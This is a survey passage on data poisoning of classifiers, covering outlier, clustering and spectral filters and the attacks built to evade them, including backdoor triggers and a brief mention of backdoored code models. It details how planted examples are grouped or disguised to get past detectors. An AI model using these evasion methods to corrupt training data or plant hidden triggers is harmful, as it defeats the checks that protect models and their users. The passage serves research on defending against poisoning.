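Outlier filters worked well against the best-known poisoning attacks of the 2010s. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, tested them on two tasks: telling spam from legitimate email in the Spambase dataset, and telling 1s from 7s in MNIST. They trained a linear classifier on 200 emails or 800 digits and added up to 20% more examples, crafted with a published attack to do as much damage as possible. For each class, the filter fitted an outlier detector to a set of trusted examples and removed any training example with a higher outlier score than 99% of them.

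| Test error | Spambase | MNIST, 1 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| 20% planted, no filter | 19.5% | 39.1% |
| 20% planted, nearest-neighbour filter | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| 20% planted, one-class SVM filter | 13.7% | 7.8% |
| 20% planted, LOF filter | 11.1% | 7.9% |

The attack failed against the filters because its designers had not planned for filtering. A linear classifier's loss on a wrongly labelled example keeps growing as the example moves further to the wrong side. An attack that only maximises damage therefore moves its examples outwards. This one stopped only at the largest value each feature can take, so the planted examples ended up far from the real ones.

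Wrong labels on real emails did less damage but were harder to catch, because the emails had ordinary contents, like the mislabelled pear in the fruit table. When 20% of the training examples were such emails, chosen at random, Spambase error was 18.0% without a filter and still 14.9% with one. Paudice and colleagues concluded that an attacker faces a trade-off between doing damage and avoiding detection.

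The trusted examples make these results look more useful than they are. In both tasks the trusted set was labeled and as large as the training set. A defender could have ignored the suspect data and trained on the trusted set alone, which should give an error near the clean figures of 11.2% and 3.7%. On the digits, that would be about half the error that remained after the best filter.

### A limit on the worst case

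A filter that stops known attacks may still fail against a new one. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) therefore calculates a limit, called a certificate, on the damage that any set of planted examples could do, given a particular dataset and filter.

The outlier filter combines two rules. The sphere rule removes an example that lies too far from the centre of its class. The slab rule measures distance only along the line through the two class centres, and removes an example that lies too far from the centre of its own class.

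The certificate follows from how training works. Let n be the number of clean examples, εn the number of planted ones, and F the region the filter accepts. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on clean and planted examples together. Since losses are never negative, the model's loss on the clean examples cannot exceed that total, and the total cannot exceed what any other model θ would have scored. So for every θ,

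clean loss of the trained model ≤ (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + ε × (the largest ℓ(θ; x, y) for any (x, y) in F).

The sum is θ's average loss on the clean data, and the remaining term is what the planted examples would add if each had the highest loss that any accepted example could have. The certificate is the smallest value of the right-hand side over all θ.

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.04 on clean examples, and the filter accepts examples with a loss of up to 1.5. With 3% planted examples, the trained model's average clean loss can be at most 0.04 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.085. An SVM's loss is at least 1 on every example it misclassifies, so it can misclassify at most 8.5% of the clean examples. If a looser filter accepted losses of up to 20, the limit would be 0.64, which is too high to be useful.

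The certificate assumes that the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data, and that the good examples the filter removes do not matter much to the model. Calculating it also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a tool for designing a defence, not as a guarantee for a running system. It does not cover neural networks, because the argument assumes that training finds the global minimum.

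The filter first used the true class centres, which no real defender knows. It was certified on two image datasets, MNIST-1-7, which contains handwritten 1s and 7s, and Dogfish, which contains photographs of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 numbers from a pretrained network. The certificates guarantee that even with 30% planted examples, no attack can push the error above 7% on MNIST-1-7 or 10% on Dogfish. The worst attack tried reached 4%.

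The filter protected text much less well than images. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, 3% planted examples raised the classifier's error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centres. The Enron collection of spam and legitimate emails was also easier to attack than the images.

A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that may include planted examples. With up to 5% planted, the filter still protected the two image datasets. With 30%, error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. This was another case of masking, but here the planted examples distorted the estimated centres instead of a standard deviation. The shifted centres rotated the slab, so it accepted points that the true slab would have excluded.

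### Five detectors against planted emails

In their next study, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang attacked a wider range of filters, testing five detectors. In the formulas below, x is an example's list of numbers, y is its label (+1 or −1), μ₊ and μ₋ are the centres of the two classes, and μ_y is the centre of the example's own class.

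- Distance to the class centre: ‖x − μ_y‖. This is the sphere rule.
- Slab: |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)|.
- Loss: max(0, 1 − y θ·x), where θ is an SVM trained on the whole set before any filtering.
- SVD: ‖x − VVᵀx‖, where the columns of V are the strongest directions in the data, just enough of them to leave 5% of its squared size unexplained. The score is the part of x that those directions cannot reproduce.
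- Nearest neighbours: the distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour.

The attacker could add examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender fitted one detector to the mixture, removed the highest-scoring 5% of each class and trained a linear SVM on the rest. The planted examples were the same whichever detector the defender chose. The error rates below are for the detector that did best against them:

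| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Error, clean data | Error, 3% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

For Enron, 3% is 124 emails. About 30% of the collection is spam, so a program that called every email legitimate would be wrong that often, and the damaged classifier was not much better. In a separate run, planting 1%, or about 41 emails, raised the error to 13%.

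The filter failed because it removed good emails instead of the planted ones, not because it removed too few. It removed about 213 of the 4,261 emails, well over the 124 planted. If the planted emails had been split equally between the classes, even the roughly 65 emails removed from the smaller class could have included all 62 planted there.

Older attacks did not get past these detectors. When the defender used the loss detector, an improved version of an attack from the 2017 study left the Enron error at 10.0%, compared with 23.7% for the strongest new attack. This fits what Paudice and colleagues had found and suggests that their filters had been tested on weak attacks.

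The detectors also differed in how much they helped. The distance-to-centre detector was essential, because without it a planted example could lie arbitrarily far from its class centre and move the model as far as the attacker liked. The slab detector lowered the error by a few percentage points on every dataset, and the loss detector did the same on Enron. Koh and colleagues report that their attacks would have been just as effective without the SVD and nearest-neighbour detectors.

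### Why tight groups pass

The detectors that added the least adapt most closely to the data. A nearest-neighbour detector gives its lowest outlier score to any example with enough identical copies, and a one-class SVM also accepts a tight group of examples, as earlier sections showed.

The SVD detector can miss a group of similar outliers because the group can form one of the directions it keeps. Suppose that all Enron emails have vectors of length 1, and that the 124 planted ones are identical and point in a direction no real email uses. That direction then holds 124/4,261, or 2.9%, of the data's squared size. The detector discards only the weakest directions, up to 5% in total, so it would discard the planted direction only if all the weaker ones together held less than about 2.1%. Thousands of rare words probably hold more than that, so the detector would keep the planted direction and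 give every planted email a score near zero. If each of the 124 emails had its own direction, each direction would hold only 0.02%. The detector would discard those directions, and the planted emails would get the highest scores in the set.

The loss detector trains on the planted examples before it scores them. Fitting one strange email lowers the total loss only a little, but a model that fits one of 124 similar emails fits them all, which lowers the total loss a good deal. The planted emails then have a low loss, and the good emails that the model now gets wrong have a high one.

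### Why the simple detectors leave room

Class centres are much harder to move. If 3% of a class lies at the edge of the accepted region, the centre moves by about 3% of the region's radius, and the filter's limits hardly change. An attacker can instead use the space inside those limits, which is very large when the data have many features.

An idealised case shows how large. Suppose that a class has d independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A good example deviates by about 1 in each feature, and these small deviations add up to a distance of about √d from the centre. A planted example can lie at the same distance with its whole deviation in one direction. The distance detector gives both the same score, but 3% of such planted examples move the class average a long way in that direction:

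| Features | Typical distance from the centre | Shift of the average with 3% planted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.3 standard deviations |
| 784 | 28 | 0.8 |
| 5,116 | 72 | 2.1 |
| 89,527 | 299 | 8.7 |

The last three rows use the feature counts of MNIST-1-7, Enron and IMDB. In real data, features such as neighbouring pixels vary together and word counts have to be whole numbers, so the actual shifts would be smaller. The slab limits how far planted examples can move along the line between the two class centres, but not in any other direction.

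The number of features does not fully explain the damage. Dogfish, like Enron, has more features than examples, yet its error rose by only about 7 points. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that the class centres in IMDB lie close together and that most of its words have little to do with whether a review is positive. Irrelevant words enlarge the accepted region without separating the classes. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) compares several datasets and similarly attributes IMDB's weakness to poor separation between the classes and to the effect of planted examples, which was larger there than on any of the others. MNIST-1-7 resisted 3% planted examples so well that the tests of filters on it had to use 10%.

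### Two positions are enough

Grouping the planted examples gets them past the flexible detectors, and Koh and colleagues proved that for common linear classifiers it does not make the examples less harmful. If it did, a nearest-neighbour filter would help the defender even when it caught nothing, because it would force the attacker into a weaker arrangement.

Their theorem applies to a defender who trains a two-class SVM or logistic regression on the examples that fall inside a fixed region for each class. Each region must be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. If a set of planted examples leads the defender to a certain model, then a set of the same size or smaller, with examples at only two positions, one in each class, leads to the same model. The number of copies at each position may be fractional.

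In an SVM, each planted example with a positive loss contributes a gradient proportional to its vector x, so several in one class have the same total effect as the same number of copies of their average. The average also has a positive loss, and the filter accepts it because the accepted region is convex.

The distance, slab, loss and SVD detectors all accept convex regions. The nearest-neighbour detector does not, but it accepts any repeated point. So the attacker loses nothing by grouping the planted examples, and the trade-off between damage and detectability that Paudice and colleagues saw does not protect the defender here. In practice the planted examples also change the accepted region, because the defender fits the detector to data that include them. Koh and colleagues argue that this refitting tends to help grouped examples get past the detector, for the reasons above.

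A defender could delete exact duplicates, but copies that differ slightly still lie close enough together to keep one another from being flagged as outliers. With more classes, the attacker needs to place examples at more positions, up to k(k − 1) for an SVM with k classes, or 90 for the ten digits. On the full ten-digit MNIST, 3% planted examples raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7%.

### Stronger regularisation made it worse

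Stronger regularisation generally increased the error when the defender used the distance filter, although the penalty it adds for large coefficients, (λ/2)‖θ‖², limits how far any single example can pull the model. Koh and colleagues designed their attacks for λ = 0.09, the value that suited the clean Enron data, and then let the defender use anything from 0.009 to 0.9.

Their explanation is that a heavily penalised model cannot fit both the good emails and the planted ones, so it fits the good ones poorly. The result also suggests that the attacks do not depend on overfitting, because if they did, more regularisation would have weakened them. Lower regularisation did not reliably stop the attacks either. At λ = 0.009, one attack caused less than 10% error, but the strongest still caused 22%. The loss detector often worked better at a higher λ, because the model then differed from the one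 the attacker had expected and no longer fitted some of the planted emails.

The loss function seems to be a deeper cause. If training could minimise the number of mistakes, a share ε of planted examples could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the training data. For 3% that is 3.1 percentage points, but Enron's error rose by about 21. The SVM's loss has no upper limit, so a few planted examples with enormous losses can outweigh many good ones. Koh and colleagues suggest trying bounded losses, such as the truncated loss that skips examples during training, but warn that these are harder to minimise and that an attacker could try to steer training into a poor local minimum.

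### What the attacker has to know

These results assume that the attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, including λ, but not which of the five detectors the defender will use. Koh and colleagues justify assuming this much knowledge as a worst case, on the principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy.

Some tests trained the filter differently from how the attack assumed, using either a single pass of gradient descent or the logistic loss instead of the SVM's. The planted emails still did their damage behind four of the five detectors, but the loss detector reduced it significantly. A defender who keeps the training method private may therefore get more from the loss detector than the main results suggest.

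They did not test an attacker who lacks the clean data, and this may be the most important gap for spam. A company's private mail is much harder to obtain than the public Enron collection. But many developers train on public datasets, which anyone can download.

The attacker needs control over the labels of the planted emails as well as their contents. This is plausible where a classifier learns from users' reports, since a person with several accounts can send an email and then report it, but less plausible where the company's own staff label the emails. The planted emails are lists of word counts that need not correspond to readable text, so a person who looked at one might find it odd, but the study assumes there are too many emails for anyone to read.

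Some of the assumptions favour the defender. The attacker can only add examples, and does not try to make the filter discard valuable good emails. The experiments show that these filters cannot be trusted to protect a linear text classifier from a capable attacker, but not how much damage a typical spammer would do.

### Keeping only the largest cluster

If tight groups are the problem, a filter can look for groups as well as for isolated points. Ding, Yang and Huang (2021), in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, studied a defence that uses DBSCAN, a common clustering method. It has two settings, a radius r and a minimum count:

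1. Call an example a core point if more than the minimum number of examples lie within r of it.
2. Link core points that lie within r of each other, and attach any other example within r of a core point. Each linked set is a cluster.
3. Treat whatever is left as isolated outliers.
4. Within each class, keep the largest cluster and remove everything else.

Suppose that 1,000 spam emails form one dense cluster and 30 planted emails are close together some distance away. The nearest-neighbour detector gives the planted emails the lowest possible scores, but DBSCAN puts them in their own cluster, which the filter deletes. TopoFilter, from the previous section, uses a similar idea.

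Ding and colleagues prove that the largest cluster is exactly the good data if the good examples come from a single connected region with a smooth edge, every planted example lies more than some distance δ outside that region, and there are enough good examples to fill it densely. If real spam comes in two separate types, such as advertisements and fake bank notices, the region is not connected and the filter would delete the rarer type.

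The number of examples required grows exponentially with the doubling dimension ρ, which measures how many directions the data vary in, regardless of how many features they have. Roughly, ρ is the smallest number such that 2^ρ balls of radius r can always cover the examples in a ball of radius 2r. If Δ is the width of the region, the required number of examples grows at least as fast as (Δ/δ)^ρ. With Δ/δ = 10 and constants left out, that means 100 examples for ρ = 2, 100,000 for ρ = 5 and 10 billion for ρ = 10. Ding and colleagues consider the requirement overly conservative because it guarantees a perfect result, which a useful filter doesn't need.

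Their experiments used one of the attacks from Koh and colleagues and another that flips labels. On Mushrooms, a dataset with 112 features, they measured how well each filter picked out the planted examples, using F1:

| Filter | F1, attack from Koh and colleagues (4% to 10% planted) | F1, flipped labels (4% to 10% planted) |
|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | 0.72 to 0.87 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| Distance to class centre | 0.65 to 0.69 | 0.34 to 0.40 |
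| Slab | 0.17 to 0.30 | below 0.1 |
| Loss | below 0.1 to 0.37 | below 0.1 to 0.60 |
| Nearest neighbours | below 0.1 to 0.17 | below 0.1 |

DBSCAN clearly did best, but the researchers adjusted r until the filter removed as many examples as the attacker had planted, a number that a real defender does not know. When the filter removes exactly that many, precision and recall are equal, so an F1 of 0.72 means that for every 100 planted examples the filter caught 72 and deleted 28 good ones.

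The attack was designed to evade the other filters in the table but not DBSCAN, so this comparison has the same weakness as the tests before 2018. The three real datasets had between 16 and 112 features, and none was a text collection like Enron or IMDB, where the earlier filters had failed worst. On artificial data, accuracy fell for most of the defences, including DBSCAN, as the researchers increased the number of directions in which the data vary.

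### Searching for the best subset is hard

A defender could also search for the subset of examples that gives the best model, instead of using outlier scores. The eta one-class SVM and least trimmed squares both work towards this. Ding and colleagues studied the simplest version, which is to choose z of n points to discard so that a hyperplane separates the rest from the origin with the widest margin. Trying every choice is impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 points out of 100.

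They proved that the problem is NP-complete. The proof turns any puzzle in 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a set of points for which a certain margin is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for the SVM problem would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but the question, known as P versus NP, remains open.

Unless P = NP, the proof also rules out any method that gets within a fraction ε of the best margin in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε. The paper says this rules out a fast approximation for any given ε, but the proof doesn't show that. Its hard cases need an ε that shrinks as the puzzle grows, so a fast method that always gets within, say, 10% of the best margin may still exist. The result also concerns the worst possible inputs, and a given mail archive may be much easier.

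### A later test on real spam

In *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2022) tested a filter on TREC 2005, a collection of about 93,000 real emails. The training set for their classifiers had roughly 8,700 legitimate emails and 8,800 spam emails, and they planted up to 6,000 more real emails in it with the wrong label. The defender had no trusted data and did not know whether any emails had been planted.

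Their filter compares the classes with each other instead of looking for sparse regions:

1. Fit a mixture model to each class, which describes the class as several typical kinds of email, each with its own word frequencies.
2. For each kind, check whether the models of the other class or the other kinds explain its emails better, and whether deleting or refitting that kind would improve the overall description.
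3. Make the single change that helps most, and repeat until no change helps.
4. Remove every email that has ended up in a different class from its label.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures how good a description is. For a model with p parameters and n emails, it is ½p log n minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the data. Lower is better, so adding a kind of email helps only if it raises the log probability by more than the penalty for its parameters. Legitimate emails planted in the spam class tend to form their own kinds there, and the model of legitimate mail fits them better. This grouping makes them easier to find.

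The results for a linear SVM, when all the planted emails were legitimate ones labelled as spam, were:

| Planted emails | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, mixture filter | Accuracy, neighbour-label filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 96.8% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | 88.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% |
| 4,000 | 79.3% | 94.1% | 83.6% |
| 6,000 | 75.0% | 93.3% | 77.5% |

With 6,000 emails planted, 40% of the emails in the spam class were legitimate. The mixture filter caught 89% of them and wrongly removed 6.5% of the good emails, which gives a precision of about 82%. The neighbour-label filter, which compares each email's label with those of its ten nearest neighbours, caught 58% and wrongly removed 21%. It does worse as more emails are planted, because the planted emails become one another's neighbours. When the researchers planted 4,000 emails in one class and 2,000 in the other, the mixture filter did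 worse, with an accuracy of 87.3%.

Li, Miller and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not know about any defence and picks emails at random. Such an attacker needs many more emails than one who knows the defence. Planting 1,000 emails, or 5.7% of the training set, lowered the unfiltered SVM's accuracy by 6.5 points, while Koh and colleagues lowered a filtered SVM's accuracy by about 21 points by planting 3%. The two collections differ, so the comparison is rough. The test by Li, Miller and colleagues shows that a defender can remove a very large number of carelessly mislabelled emails without trusted data. It is not known whether the mixture filter would catch examples designed to fit its own model of spam, the kind of attack that defeated the other detectors.

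### Evidence from outside the examples

Some defences use information that the examples do not contain. Koh and colleagues describe one from 2008 that trains a model on a small trusted set, adds one suspect example, retrains, and rejects the example if the model changes too much. It needs a new training run for each example, and it may miss planted emails that do little harm individually but a lot together. Other researchers have worked on statistical methods with provable guarantees, including Sever, which looks for a direction that the gradients of the bad examples share.

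Another defence from 2008 uses when each example arrived. Over a long enough period, an attack should show up only in short stretches, so a filter can compare models trained on different stretches and discard the outliers. This approach needs reliable dates and works only when the bad examples arrive close together.

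## Filters that look for a shared direction

Planted examples can each look ordinary, as the spam emails of Koh and colleagues did, but to do damage they have to pull the model in a common direction. A small group of points that moves the average of a dataset also spreads the data out in the direction of the move. A filter can look for that extra spread even when no single point looks unusual. The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when a minority of the data is bad.

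### The mean and the variance move together

In the idealised case from the spam section, with 100 features, the good examples have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction and lie about 10 from the centre. If 5% of the data is bad and all of it is at one location at that same distance, a distance rule flags none of the bad examples, and they move the mean by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

Along the direction of that move, the variance is

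(1 − ε)V_good + ε V_bad + ε(1 − ε)D²,

where ε is the bad share, V_good and V_bad are the variances within each group, and D is the distance between the groups' means. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, build their proofs on this formula. Here it gives 0.95 + 0 + 0.0475 × 100 = 5.7, compared with 0.95 in every other direction. The filter uses the difference:

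1. Find the direction in which the data vary most, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
2. Project each example onto it, which means measuring its position along that direction relative to the mean. The square of that position is the outlier score.
3. Remove or down-weight the examples with the highest scores.
4. Recompute the mean and the direction, and repeat until no direction has an unusually large variance.

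In the example, each bad point scores 9.5² = 90.25, and the average good point scores 1.25.

It is hard for bad points to shift the mean without also raising the variance. If a share ε of the data moves the mean by δ, those points lie on average δ/ε from the true mean along that direction, and they add at least δ²/ε to the variance around it. A smaller group must lie further out to shift the mean by the same amount, so it adds more variance. To move the mean by 0.5, a group of 5% must lie 10 away and adds 5 to the variance, while a group of 1% must lie 50 away and adds 25.

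Diakonikolas and Kane note that the filter only needs to catch the bad points that together shift the estimate, and that the others may be impossible to tell from good ones. For example, if the bad 5% lay at distance 10 in random directions, their errors would mostly cancel. With 1,000 points in total, the mean would move by only about 0.07, and no direction would stand out.

A group closer to the centre can also pass, but it does less harm:

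| Distance of the bad 5% | Shift of the mean | Variance along that direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.70 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1.38 |

Among 1,000 good points with 100 features, the largest variance along any direction is about 1.7 by chance alone, so the filter would probably miss the group at distance 3. With enough data, the damage that gets past the filter stays about the same as the number of features grows, while a distance rule lets through more damage with every added feature.

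### Where to cut

If the good data follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve, the filter can calculate how many points should lie beyond any distance and set its cutoff where there are too many. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) also covers the harder case in which only a limit on the variance is known. In that case, the filter picks the cutoff at random, with higher cutoffs more likely.

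A random cutoff works because it removes examples roughly in proportion to their scores. In the example with 1,000 points, the 50 bad points have a total score of about 4,510 and the 950 good points about 1,190. If the filter picks its cutoff uniformly at random between zero and the highest score, it removes all the bad points and, on average, about 13 good ones. Any single draw may remove many more good points, but the paper proves that the total loss of good points stays proportional to ε with high probability.

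A direct implementation of an earlier version removed no outliers in many realistic cases because the constants from the theory were too cautious, so the researchers tuned the cutoffs on data.

### Sever: the same test on gradients

Training a classifier involves averaging the gradients of its examples. At the end of training, these gradients sum to roughly zero. If 1% of the examples are bad and the good ones still have an average gradient of length 0.1, the bad ones must have an average gradient of length about 9.9 in the opposite direction. A small group of bad examples that keeps the model away from the right answer therefore has large, aligned gradients.

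Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, turn this into a filter that works with any ordinary training method:

1. Train the model on all the examples still in the set.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained parameters and subtract the average gradient.
3. Stack these vectors into a matrix with one row per example, and find its top right singular vector v, the direction in which the gradients vary most.
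4. Give each example the squared length of its gradient's projection onto v as an outlier score.
5. If the scores are small overall, stop. Otherwise draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, remove every example at or above it, and start again.

The gradient-norm filter from the training-loop section uses only the length of each gradient. Sever can flag a gradient of ordinary length if many others point the same way.

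Sever's guarantee requires that, at every parameter setting the model could take, the gradients of the good examples have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and an average within σ√ε of the true population average. Then, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns parameters at which no small change reduces the true loss at a rate above a constant times σ√ε plus the training method's own tolerance. The bound does not grow with the number of features. For convex losses, it also implies a loss close to the best possible. For a neural network, it implies only that the true loss is nearly flat around those parameters, and the model could still be poor.

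The theory requires far more data than the experiments had, so its guarantees don't cover the test results. For an SVM, the required number of examples grows roughly as d/ε, where d is the number of features and ε is the fraction of bad examples. The Enron spam set has 5,116 features, so with 1% bad examples the theory requires about 500,000 emails, ignoring constant factors. The training set has 4,137. For linear regression, the paper's formula is d⁵/ε², which exceeds 10¹³ for the drug dataset described below.

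### Sever on drug data and spam

In the experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues replaced the random cutoff with a simpler rule that removes a fixed share of the highest scores in each of a few rounds. They compared Sever with training on everything, with filters based on distance, loss or gradient length, and with RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets and keeps the best:

| Task | Planted examples | Error, clean data | Error, Sever | Error, alternatives |
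|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein activity of drug candidates (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |
| Enron spam (error rate) | 1% | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% |

The drug task used ridge regression on 3,084 training examples with 410 features. Once planted examples passed about 5.5%, most of the alternative filters did worse than no filter, because they removed mainly good data and left a higher proportion of bad data. With only a few planted examples, every method beat the model trained on the clean set. The researchers think this is because the original data contained some natural outliers, which all the filters caught.

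Sever also discarded a lot of good data. In each of four rounds on the drug set, it removed about half as many examples as the researchers had planted. In total it removed about twice as many as they had planted, so at least half of the removed examples must have been good.

On Enron, the filter had to remove even more emails. An attacker can put every planted email into the smaller class, so the filter removed a larger share of both classes. With 3% planted and about 30% of the emails spam, that comes to about a tenth of each class, or more than 400 emails to catch about 124.

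With 3% of the training data planted, the worst attack raised Sever's error to 13.5%. Forty-two of 48 attacks never raised it above 7%, but the other six raised it much further. In those six, the first trained model classified some planted emails correctly by a wide enough margin that their SVM gradients were exactly zero. Sever could not score these emails highly until it had removed others and retrained, which is another case of masking, this time across rounds. With three rounds instead of two, Sever's error on those six attacks fell to 7.4% or less.

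Diakonikolas and colleagues chose the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded, which a real defender would not know. The spam attacks came from Koh and colleagues, who had designed them to evade other detectors. Diakonikolas and colleagues searched many settings for the one that hurt Sever most, which is a tougher test than a single attack, but none of the attacks was designed to hide a shared gradient direction.

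### Images with a hidden trigger

Some attackers plant a backdoor in a model by adding a small mark, called a trigger, to some training images and giving those images the wrong label. The trained model then assigns the attacker's chosen label to any image with the trigger. It still classifies normal images correctly, so test accuracy does not reveal the backdoor.

For a network with a million parameters and 50,000 training images, Sever's gradient matrix would have 50 billion entries. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use a much smaller matrix, made of the features that the network computes in one of its last layers:

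1. Train the network on the whole set, including any planted images.
2. For each label, collect the feature vectors of all the images with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the top right singular vector of the resulting matrix, and score each image by its squared projection onto it.
4. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class, 1.5 times as many as the user thinks an attacker could have planted there.
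5. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The method did not work on raw pixels because ordinary images vary too much. Training amplifies the trigger in the learned features because it reliably predicts the planted label. Adding planted cars to CIFAR-10's images of cats raised the largest singular value of the features from 1,017 to 1,884, but raised the next largest only from 892 to 1,031.

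The main experiments on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, added 250 or 500 planted images to one class. Before filtering, the trigger worked on 74% to 99.9% of test images. The filter removed every planted image in nine of 16 runs. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, but after retraining the trigger worked on only 2.0% of test images, compared with 1.2% for a network that had never seen planted data. The researchers also merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class to make the good images more varied, and the filter still removed every planted car from it.

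Tran and colleagues prove that the projection separates the two groups if their means lie at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where σ² is the largest variance within either group:

| Planted share of the class | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ |
| 5% | 11.0σ |
| 1% | 24.5σ |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the 100-feature example, a group that makes up 5% of the examples at a distance of 10σ falls just short of it, but the filter separates the groups easily. The table may still help explain why a small number of planted images is harder to find. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that attacks on code models succeeded 100% of the time in every setting it tested, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

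### Good data with uneven variance

The direction of greatest variance may be unrelated to the bad points. Suppose the good examples in the 100-feature case have a variance of 25 in one direction, perhaps because photographs differ a lot in brightness. The 5% group still raises the variance in its own direction to 5.7, but brightness has the greatest variance, at about 24. The planted points have average brightness, so they score close to zero, and the filter removes the brightest and darkest good images.

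Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found this pattern in real features and designed a filter to correct for it by whitening, which rescales the data until the good examples vary equally in every direction. In the example, whitening divides the brightness direction by 5, and the bad direction becomes the strongest. An ordinary covariance estimate would not help, because it includes the planted points. It would shrink their direction to a variance of 1 along with all the others. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the covariance:

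1. Project the features onto their k strongest directions. A robust covariance estimate for all 4,096 features would need a number of images proportional to 4,096²/ε², and each class has about 5,000.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the good images with a robust method, and whiten the data with them.
3. Score each image, giving more weight to directions that still have a high variance.
4. Remove 1.5 times the assumed number of planted images and retrain.

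The score, called quantum entropy or QUE, is a weighted average of an image's squared positions along all k directions. For k = 100, with a variance of 5.7 in one direction and 1 in the rest, the strongest direction gets e⁴ ≈ 55 times the weight of each of the others, or about 36% of the total. Using only the top direction would work less well when the bad images spread over several directions, and weighting all directions equally would dilute a signal found in just one.

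Hayase and colleagues planted trucks labelled as deer in CIFAR-10 and measured how often the trigger still worked after filtering and retraining:

| Planted images | No filter | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 planted images, Spectral Signatures made the backdoor stronger by removing clean images. It also failed with 250, although Tran and colleagues had usually succeeded with that number, so its success depends on the trigger and the pair of classes. When the planted images carried two or three different triggers, which spreads them over more directions, it failed even with 500, while SPECTRE still stopped the attack.

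SPECTRE's filter caught 124 of 125 planted images when it whitened with the robust covariance estimate, 51 when it used the ordinary covariance, and none without whitening.

The choice of k matters too. With k fixed at 20, the filter caught an average of 77% of planted images across the attacks, but none in its worst case. SPECTRE therefore tries many values of k. For each one, it whitens the whole class with the covariance of the images it would keep, then it chooses the k that gives the highest average score. This raised the average caught to 98% and the worst case to 87%. Running the same procedure on each class also identifies the class under attack.

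### An unknown share of bad examples

Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and the version of Sever used in the experiments all need an estimate of how many examples an attacker has planted. If the user expects 1% of the data to be planted and the true share is 5%, a filter that removes 1.5 times the expected share leaves in planted examples amounting to at least 3.5% of the original data. The theoretical version of Sever instead needs σ, the spread of the good gradients, which the user does not know either.

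Overestimating the number of poisoned examples leads a filter to remove good data. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran both image filters on CIFAR-10 without planting any poisoned images. Spectral Signatures removed 15% of the images, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. SPECTRE removed 1.5%, and accuracy fell to 91.6%.

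Even with the right number, Spectral Signatures removes many good images because it filters every class. When the researchers planted 150 images with a standard patch trigger, it removed 98% of them but also 4.2% of the good images, or about 14 good images for each bad one. SPECTRE removed only 0.2% of the good images because it filters a single class. This works only if it picks the right class, which it did in every attack that worked on more than a third of test images.

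### Bad examples that do not stand apart

These image filters assume that planted and good images of the same class form separate groups in the network's features, which Qi and colleagues call the latent separability assumption. They suggest that it usually holds because the network may learn a signal for the trigger so strong that it overwhelms everything else in the image, or may learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to its normal task. Tran and colleagues had suggested that this tendency was a barrier for attackers, who would have to keep training from producing a signature.

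Qi and colleagues found that attackers can do this without controlling the training. They designed two attacks that keep the network from relying on the trigger alone, so that a planted image's features also reflect what the picture shows. With 150 planted images in CIFAR-10, they got these results:

| Attack | Planted images removed, Spectral Signatures | Planted images removed, SPECTRE | Trigger still works after SPECTRE |
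|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier attacks | 54% to 98% | 96% to 100% | 1% to 8% |
| Adapted attack, blended trigger | 13% | 7% | 69% |
| Adapted attack, patch trigger | 10% | 0% | 95% |

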